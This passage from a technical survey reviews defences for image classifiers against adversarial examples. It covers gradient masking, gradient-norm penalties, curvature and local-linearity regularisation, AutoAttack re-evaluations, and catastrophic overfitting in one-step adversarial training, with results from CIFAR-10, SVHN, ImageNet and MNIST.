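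Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all proposed as resistant to an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random, or too small or large to use. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

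One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. The resulting gradients were only approximately right, but the attack still worked over many steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, it reduced accuracy from a reported 50% to zero.

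Adversarial training by the method of Mądry and colleagues survived. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and the new attacks did not invalidate its original claims. None of the nine defences was a gradient penalty, so the study did not test one, but it gave later researchers five warning signs to check for:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
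- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more trials, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each of these signs means that the attack is missing changes that fool the model. For example, an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy has to reach zero eventually. Athalye and colleagues warn that a model could show none of these signs and still have masked gradients.

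### A penalty without the second differentiation

In 2019, Finlay and Oberman tried to answer both doubts about gradient penalties: that they masked gradients and that double backpropagation was too slow for large networks. They conceded that the penalty had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

Their method estimates the slope by measuring the loss at two nearby points:

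‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

Here d is the input gradient scaled to length one, and h is a small step, set to 0.01. Training computes d with one ordinary backward pass and then treats it as a constant. It then evaluates the loss at x and at x + hd, and a second ordinary backward pass gives the derivatives with respect to the weights. This avoids differentiating through a backward pass, and on CIFAR-10 networks it was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. For ℓ∞ attacks, each entry of d is instead the sign of the corresponding gradient entry, divided by √N, where N is the number of input values. This gives a scaled version of the gradient's squared ℓ1 norm.

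The idea had a precedent in DataGrad. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), Ororbia and colleagues had rederived the double-backpropagation formula under that name, but implemented it by finding adversarial examples and penalising the rise in loss from each original to its altered copy.

Written this way, the penalty resembles FGSM adversarial training. Both compute the input gradient, move the input along it and evaluate the loss again. They differ most in the length of the step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Finlay and Oberman's ℓ∞ version moves each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.0002, whereas an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move it by 0.031. The step is so short that the penalty still measures the slope almost exactly at the original input. Finlay and Oberman argue that the error in this estimate grows with the curvature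 of the loss, so training that shrinks the estimated slope also discourages some curvature.

They also explain why the gradient norm is squared. To first order, an attacker limited to changes of a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size gains an amount proportional to the norm itself. If the attacker can instead make a change v of any size, but ‖v‖²/2δ is subtracted from the gain, the largest net gain is, to first order, (δ/2) times the squared dual norm of the gradient. The squared penalty thus corresponds to an attacker with no sharp limit on the size of the change.

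### Ruling out masking, and the limits of the certified bound

To check for masking, Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks on 1,000 random images from each dataset and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The attacks were PGD; Carlini–Wagner, which works on the gap between the model's scores instead of the cross-entropy loss; Boundary, which uses no gradients; and LogBarrier, which does not rely only on the slope near the original image. PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, but one of the other three did on a significant portion of images. Using PGD alone would therefore have overstated robustness.

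They supported the attacks with their lower bound on the change an attacker needs, which measures the loss ℓ as the highest wrong probability minus the probability of the correct label. This value is negative when the prediction is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary. No change of size ε or less can alter the prediction if

( −ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the norm on the gradient is the dual of the attack's norm, and ω(ε) is the most by which the true loss can exceed its straight-line approximation within distance ε. If the correct label leads by 0.6, ω(0.2) is 0.1 and the gradient norm is 2, the left side is 0.25, and the prediction is safe against any change up to 0.2.

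This bound would be a certificate if anyone could compute ω, but that is impossible for all but the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω by sampling many points and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest values. The estimates were sometimes too low. For the strongly penalised CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, the bound gave a maximum error rate of 55.3%, but the attacks produced 58.7%. The bound also failed at 2/255 for the weakly penalised model and one of the adversarially trained models. Finlay and Oberman call the bound a heuristic measure.

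Randomised smoothing provided a sounder check. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and certifies a distance within which that answer holds. At an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the penalised model had a certified error of 63%, compared with 92% for the undefended model. Earlier work had reached 57% with smoothing alone and 43% with smoothing and adversarial training together. The penalty therefore produced some real robustness, but less than adversarial training did.

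### Accuracy at small and large budgets

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies under the strongest of Finlay and Oberman's attacks, converted from their error rates. Adversarial training used seven-step PGD, and the gradient penalty was the squared ℓ1 version.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
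| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly better, by about five points, but with more than double the training time. The penalty looks worse when models with similar clean accuracy are compared. The model trained adversarially at 2/255 and the one trained with a penalty of λ = 0.1 are within 0.3 points on ordinary images, but the first is 8 points more accurate at 2/255 and more than 16 points more accurate at 8/255. It also beats the model trained with the stronger penalty on all three accuracy measures.

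Under ℓ2 attacks the order reversed. The average distance to the nearest adversarial image was 0.81 for a model with a strong squared ℓ2 penalty and 0.74 for the better adversarially trained model. But the adversarially trained model had been trained on ℓ∞ attacks rather than the ℓ2 attacks used in the test, and the penalised model's error rate on clean images was four percentage points higher.

Both methods made the loss flatter with respect to the input. The input gradient of the probability gap used in the bound had an average ℓ2 length of 3.05 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.35 with the strong ℓ2 penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez had found that their adversarially trained SVHN model had gradients about as large as those of an ordinary model. They used single steps at a much larger budget and measured a different loss, so the results do not contradict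 each other.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman reported results only for the gradient penalty, because multi-step adversarial training took too long to run. They counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the model's five highest scores, so the figures are higher than ordinary accuracy would be. With a strong squared ℓ2 penalty, accuracy at 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%. Training took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary model. The results showed that a gradient penalty could be used at ImageNet scale, but not how it compared with adversarial training there.

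### Why the penalty fades as the budget grows

Yu and colleagues had already found a similar decline in 2018, when they retested the Ross and Doshi-Velez penalty with stronger attacks. They used ten steps of the Basic Iterative Method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. On MNIST, the penalised model's accuracy was 87.9% at ε = 0.1, 19.9% at 0.2 and 0% at 0.3. Testing with one-step FGSM alone would have missed the complete failure at 0.3, where it gave an accuracy of 18.3%.

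Their CIFAR-10 results include a second penalty of their own design, on the gradient of the score gap instead of the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 6/255 | 9/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-entropy gradient penalty | 86.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Score-gap gradient penalty | 84.2% | 54.6% | 29.5% | 20.3% |
| Score-gap penalty and adversarial examples | 83.1% | 62.7% | 39.3% | 30.3% |
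| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 79.4% | 64.2% | 49.3% | 41.1% |

The cross-entropy penalty gave almost no protection, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the effect of confidence on cross-entropy seen in the logistic example. Penalising the score gap removes that problem and recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training at 3/255, with higher clean accuracy. It still trails adversarial training by 10 points at 3/255 and by about 20 points at the larger budgets. They attribute the widening gap to the Taylor approximation behind every gradient penalty, which holds only close to the original input.

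Finlay and Oberman's penalty kept 41% accuracy at 8/255, while the cross-entropy penalty in Yu and colleagues' test kept less than 1% at 9/255. This difference is harder to explain, because the two experiments used different networks, norms, penalty strengths and ways of computing the gradient, and neither shows which of these mattered. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence against gradient penalties in general. The widening gap appears in both experiments, so it is stronger evidence.

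How much these methods slow training depends on whether one measures the time per step or the total time to convergence. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the time per batch, while FGSM adversarial training roughly tripled it. Yu and colleagues measured a similar 2.1-fold increase per pass through the data, but their penalised CIFAR-10 model needed about 100 passes to converge instead of 30, so its total training time was about seven times that of ordinary training. In their implementation, multi-step adversarial training needed more than 400 passes, each of which included a search for adversarial examples.

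All these experiments predate AutoAttack, so the figures could be too high for both methods. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020) described double backpropagation as falling short of expectations for classification, and applied it instead to networks that reconstruct their input. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited gradient penalties for classification in 2024. Their penalised ImageNet model stayed robust under AutoAttack, including its gradient-free attack. It also passed two checks for gradient masking: accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attack budget grew, and PGD's results converged smoothly as the number of steps increased.

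## Penalising curvature instead of slope

A gradient penalty measures the slope of the loss only at the original input, so it misses any increase in slope elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Three methods published in 2018 and 2019 therefore aim for flatness in input space by also controlling how the loss behaves away from the original input.

An example with a single input value shows the problem. Let r be the change to the input, limited to a size of 0.1, and suppose a two-class model gives the wrong label once its loss exceeds log 2, about 0.693. The table compares two possible losses around the same input.

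| Within the budget of 0.1 | Curved loss, 0.3 + 100r² | Straight loss, 0.3 + 2r |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the original input | 0 | 2 |
| Second derivative | 200 | 0 |
| Largest gap between the loss and its tangent | 1.0 | 0 |
| Steepest slope | 20 | 2 |
| Worst loss | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With a gradient penalty of weight 0.1, the total loss is 0.3 for the curved model and 0.5 for the straight one, so training would favour the curved model. But an attacker can flip the curved model's label with an input change of 0.063, while flipping the straight model's label takes a change of 0.197. The second derivative, the tangent gap and the steepest slope all rank the two models correctly. Curvature regularisation (CURE) penalises an estimate of the second derivative, local linearity regularisation penalises the tangent gap, and local flatness regularisation penalises the steepest slope.

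### Adversarial training lowers curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, began by measuring what adversarial training does to the loss. They took ResNet-18 networks already trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and continued training them on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through SVHN. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

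For a picture, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H, with one row and one column per input value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. The eigenvectors of H are directions in input space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its direction. Building the whole matrix would cost too much, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated its product with a direction z from two gradients:

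Hz ≈ ( ∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ) / h

The step h must not be too small. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero at almost every point, even if the slope changes abruptly from one piece to the next. A larger step picks up those changes.

The curvature, averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply on both datasets. Only a few eigenvalues were large to begin with, so an ordinary network's loss bends strongly in a few directions and little in the rest.

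The fall in curvature also reduced how much an attacker gains from extra steps. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the original image points in roughly the right direction even at the perturbation limit, so one step lowers accuracy almost as much as twenty.

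Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that robustness requires less curvature, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The two claims are compatible because a linear loss can still rise sharply under a small input change if its slope is steep, and curvature adds to that rise.

### Robustness bounds from a quadratic model

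To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around x by its second-order Taylor expansion. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed positive here) and u the direction that belongs to it. If r* is the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that fools the approximated model, then

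(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

A change of length α raises the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the slope and ½να² through the curvature. Solving for the length at which these add up to c gives the lower bound on the left side. The right side is the length an attacker needs when moving only along u. This attack succeeds, so the smallest successful change cannot be longer.

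Both bounds shrink as ν grows. With ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and g·u = 0.5, the smallest change that fools the model has a length between 0.62 and 0.78 when ν is 2, and between 0.39 and 0.44 when ν is 8. A larger gradient in the same direction also lowers both bounds, so controlling curvature does not remove the need to control slope.

The bounds coincide if the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The gradient is therefore a good indication of the direction in which the loss curves most, which proved useful for designing a penalty.

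These formulas bound the quadratic model, and the real network may differ from it, as the logistic loss did at the larger budget. A guarantee for the network itself needs a limit on curvature at every input an attacker can reach. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes such a limit from the network's layers and proposes penalising it during training.

### The CURE penalty

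Low curvature might be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without minimising the loss on adversarial examples.

Their starting point is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Estimating that average would take many directions, each with its own backward pass. Since only a few directions have high curvature and the gradient points towards them, they use a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one. The penalty is

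‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. This penalty needs only two backward passes to compute, but the weight update must then differentiate through both gradients, as in double backpropagation.

CURE moves the input in the same direction as FGSM, but it does not search for a worst point. It penalises the network if its gradient at the moved image differs from its gradient at the original, and does not require it to classify the moved image correctly. Of the three methods, only CURE is purely a regularisation method.

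Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the penalty for 20 passes to networks that had already finished ordinary training. The table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 steps on SVHN.

| Dataset, network and budget | Training | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
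| | Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, 12/255 | CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| | Adversarial training | 93% | 33% |

Ordinary training left less than 1% accuracy under attack in all three settings. CURE recovers most of the robustness of adversarial training but is four to seven points behind, and its clean accuracy is also lower in two of the three settings. The SVHN figures for adversarial training come from another paper, so that comparison is less exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their results "comparable", which is a little generous, though they also concede that CURE does slightly worse.

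The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 also had very similar curvature to the adversarially trained one. Although the penalty covers a single direction per image, the estimated curvature over all directions fell during training as robust accuracy rose.

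Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks robust by lowering curvature. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a network can also reduce the CURE penalty by making its gradients smaller. If the loss varies half as much everywhere, its gradient and Hessian both halve, and the penalty falls to a quarter. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this by dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. A network can have low curvature by that measure and still not be robust, because its gradients can be steep.

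Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from either poorly chosen settings or effects beyond second order. *SOAR* (2020) stays at second order but derives its penalty from an upper bound on the worst loss under the full quadratic approximation, including the slope. A more recent result suggests that local approximations become inadequate as the budget grows. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) trains against a few directions computed from the network's weights, which takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Its models match 40-step adversarial training up to a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.012 and three-step training up to 0.02, but multi-step training does better beyond that.

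CURE's speed advantage also depends on the baseline. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare its two backward passes with about ten for a strong attack. But *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found explicit curvature penalties about four times slower than ordinary training.

### Penalising the gap between the loss and its tangent

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, started from the computation time of the inner maximisation. The obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer PGD steps, so they trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Robust accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0% with one or two steps, 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen.

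They traced the collapse to the shape of the loss, which they measured by its largest distance from the tangent within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

This gap was around 10 for networks trained with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Networks trained on the weaker attacks had learned a jagged loss surface, on which a short gradient search misses adversarial examples that exist nearby.

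For any change δ within the budget, the gap leads to the bound

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇ₓL(x) | + γ(ε, x)

The change in loss is the tangent's estimate plus an error, and γ is the largest that error can be. Unlike the quadratic bounds, this bound involves no approximation. For both losses in the opening table, it equals the worst loss (1.3 and 0.5).

Local linearity regularisation adds both parts of the bound to the ordinary loss, with weights λ and μ:

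L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇ₓL(x) |

where δ* is the change at which the gap is largest. Finding δ* takes an inner search. Training runs PGD from a random starting point, with steps that increase the gap instead of the loss. The method therefore stands between the two families. It looks for a worst point like adversarial training, but the point is worst for the tangent approximation, and the classification loss still applies only to the original image.

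For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues show that a small gap also limits the slope. Apart from an approximation error, |δ·∇ₓL(x)| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. If p is 0.9 and the gap is 0.01, the tangent can predict a change of at most about 0.15. A steep straight loss, like the one in the table, has no gap, but it is unlikely with cross-entropy, which curves even when the network's scores are perfectly linear. Even so, removing the slope term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

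#### CIFAR-10 under weak and strong attacks

Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same network, WideResNet-28-8, with the same smooth activation function, softplus. The choice of activation can itself matter, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature functions largely prevent robust overfitting. One competitor, TRADES, is related to adversarial training and explicitly trades off clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The weaker attack in the table takes 20 signed gradient steps. The stronger one targets each wrong label in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts. Both attacks limit perturbations to 8/255.

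| Training | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training is 2.5 points more accurate than local linearity regularisation under the weaker attack but 2.3 points less accurate under the stronger one. Its clean accuracy is also slightly lower. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may mask gradients to some degree. When the loss is nearly linear, by contrast, a weak attack achieves most of the increase in loss that a strong one would.

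CURE also did much better here than a published CURE model, which had only 37.6% accuracy under the stronger attack. Qin and colleagues credit most of the improvement in their retrained baselines to the learning-rate schedule, so the original training probably caused part of CURE's earlier deficit. With matched training, CURE is 3.4 points behind adversarial training.

#### ImageNet and training time

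Local linearity regularisation made a larger gain on ImageNet, where it reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy with a ResNet-152 and a budget of 4/255, against 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. The regularisation method's inner search took two steps instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores.

Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, and they left out their strongest attack because aiming at all 1,000 ImageNet labels would have taken days. Both details weaken this comparison, but the lead is probably real, because 7.3 points is more than chance would explain and the stronger attack had favoured local linearity on CIFAR-10. The fivefold saving in time is less certain. It is relative to 30-step adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 four steps had worked about as well as sixteen. The search is also not always short, since the local linearity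 models used 10 or 15 steps on CIFAR-10.

Still, shortening the search harms this method far less than it harms adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two steps and only the gap term kept 44.5% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. With one step, the gap term alone gave only 1.6%.

Local linearity regularisation lost its advantage on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues doubt that this budget is a sensible test. In one attacked photograph of a bobsled, for example, the kerb beside the track had vanished and faint new objects had appeared on the white background.

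Later work reused the tangent gap to stabilise low-compute adversarial training. For example, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) aims to prevent catastrophic overfitting this way. In 2024, Rocamora and colleagues removed the search for the largest gap. According to *SORA* (2026), their penalty, ELLE, picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then squares the difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the losses at the other two. This takes three forward passes.

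### Penalising the steepest slope

*Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* argues that the loss need not be linear. It penalises G, the largest gradient norm within the perturbation budget ε, since the loss can rise by at most εG within that budget. If the search region is only the point x, this becomes the ordinary gradient penalty.

This method also combines the worst-case search of adversarial training with a flatness penalty. During training, PGD searches for the image within the budget where the gradient is largest, and the weight update then reduces the gradient there. Each search step takes more computation than in adversarial training, because increasing the size of a gradient requires differentiating that gradient again. The paper doesn't report training times.

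The argument against linearity relies on plots of the loss around two MNIST images, where a robust model's loss looked flat but not straight. Small ripples in the loss can leave an attacker little to gain, but a loss that flat also stays close to its tangent. If no gradient within the budget is larger than G, the loss and its tangent can each change by at most εG, so the gap between them is at most 2εG. A model that is flat enough is therefore nearly linear by Qin and colleagues' measure. A nearly linear loss can still be steep, which is why local linearity regularisation includes a slope term.

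However, the bound from G can be much looser, because it applies the steepest slope over the whole distance. For the curved loss in the opening table, the bound is 2.3, while the true worst loss is 1.3.

The experiments cover only MNIST, at ε = 0.3. Under 40-step PGD, local flatness regularisation kept 96.8% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for adversarial training, 95.6% for local linearity and 95.7% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was within 0.2 points for all four. Local flatness regularisation also led under the other three attacks, but these leads are too small to be strong evidence that it is more robust. The local linearity baseline used settings that Qin and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-10, and all the attacks relied on gradients. When Croce and Hein tested nine other MNIST defences with AutoAttack, all nine lost at least one point from their reported accuracy and four lost more than five.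 Of AutoAttack's component attacks, the gradient-free Square Attack usually lowered accuracy the most.

### Re-tests with AutoAttack

The 49 models Croce and Hein tested included two trained with CURE and one trained with local linearity regularisation. The table compares these three with two adversarially trained models, all tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
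|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity, WideResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training (Rice and colleagues), WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 58% | 53.4% |

CURE lost less than three points, about as much as the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, whereas several other defences in the same test lost more than 20. This small loss showed that CURE's robustness was real. But the larger CURE model was 5.5 points less robust than that adversarially trained model, and its clean accuracy was four points lower.

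The local linearity model was the only one of the 49 whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. Croce and Hein attribute this to the original evaluation, which used an attack that needed far more computation than theirs. The model's accuracy was almost nine points above that of Mądry and colleagues' model and less than a point below that of Rice and colleagues' larger one. The only other CIFAR-10 models that scored higher at this perturbation budget used additional training data or pre-training.

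The test did not include Qin and colleagues' ImageNet model or any model trained with local flatness regularisation. The only ImageNet model tested at 4/255 was adversarially trained, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%. The 47.0% reported for local linearity on ImageNet therefore still depends on the attack used by the method's inventors.

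## One-step adversarial training and the penalty that keeps it from failing

The curvature and linearity penalties replaced adversarial training, wholly or in part. A similar penalty can instead keep one-step adversarial training from failing. This is the form of adversarial training that needs the least compute, and it builds every attacked image with a single FGSM step. The penalty concerns how flat the loss is around the inputs, although one recent explanation of why one-step training fails concerns the weights.

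### What one step saves

For each batch of images, PGD-10 training needs eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one to update the weights, while one-step training needs two. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) timed both on CIFAR-10. One pass through the training set took 59.1 seconds with PGD-10 and 11.0 seconds with one-step training.

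In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made one-step training workable at 8/255 by adding a random start. Their version moves the image to a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, takes a signed step and clips the result back into the budget. They found that training could still fail if the step was too large, or if the learning-rate schedule or number of epochs was unsuitable.

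### Collapse within one epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They saw the drop on training images too, which distinguishes it from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images. The timing varies, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the collapse around epoch 13 with the same dataset and budget.

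Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, FGSM or this version of PGD-3 would conclude that the model was improving.

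### Why the attack stops finding high loss

FGSM finds the worst change if the input gradient is constant within the budget, but it can fail badly if the loss curves. Suppose the loss is 0.3 at the original image, rises to 1.2 halfway to the budget's limit and falls to 0.2 at the limit. FGSM goes to the limit in one step, so training records a loss of 0.2, while an attack with smaller steps would find the peak. Training can therefore reduce its objective by making the loss more curved, without making the model more robust.

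Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals one if the gradients always point the same way and is about zero if they are perpendicular. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Before then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as strong an attack as many steps.

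A newly initialised network has high alignment (0.85 for the ResNet-18), which helps explain why FGSM training works at first. To see how a network loses alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters, using a perturbation size of 10/255. One filter became an edge detector, which amplifies small differences between neighbouring pixels. Slight noise then switched many ReLU units on or off and changed the gradient's direction. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

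Lin found that the FGSM step lowered the loss on some training images when it should have raised it, as in the example with the peak. Lin calls these abnormal adversarial examples. With a random start and a budget of 16/255, a few existed before the collapse, and their number grew 19-fold in the epoch when it happened. Lin argues that training on them bends the loss further, which produces more of them. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so they probably speed it up but are not its only cause.

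### What a random start changes

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start only moves the collapse to larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, and FGSM training with a random start worked up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start model had 0% robust accuracy.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the training attacks more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, whereas an attack with a random start can also produce smaller changes. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD-10 to use only changes of exactly +ε or −ε during training. The model had 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so the variety was unnecessary.

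They attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, for which the straight-line approximation is more accurate. With the recommended settings at 8/255, the clipped perturbation has, on average, the same ℓ2 length as one that moves every value by about 7/255. FGSM with a fixed step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start. Both results used early stopping, which keeps the weights saved before any collapse.

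### GradAlign

A shorter step limits the attack as well as the error in the approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore kept the full FGSM step and added a penalty, GradAlign, that stops the gradient from turning within the budget. The training objective for one image is

L(x + δ) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

where δ is the FGSM change and η is a new random change within the budget. For gradients of (3, −0.1) and (2, 0.4), the cosine is 0.97 and the penalty is 0.03 before multiplying by λ. If the second gradient were (−0.1, 3), the penalty would be 1.07.

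The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. Multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged, but would increase the CURE penalty a hundredfold. This suits FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient and works well on a steep loss as long as the loss is linear. The adversarial loss already discourages steepness, so the penalty only has to keep the attack accurate.

GradAlign also avoids the inner search of local linearity regularisation, because it compares the original image with a random point instead of the worst one. A random point seems to be enough, since gradient alignment closely tracked the agreement between the FGSM and PGD perturbations in all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments.

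They also combined FGSM training with two earlier penalties, to check whether any control of the gradient would be enough to prevent the failure. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

| Penalty added to FGSM training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
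| Squared ℓ2 gradient norm | 77.5% | 46.7 ± 1.3% | 56.4% | 13.6 ± 11.2% |
| CURE | 80.2% | 47.3 ± 0.2% | 62.4% | 25.4 ± 0.3% |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6 ± 0.2% | 58.5% | 28.9 ± 0.7% |

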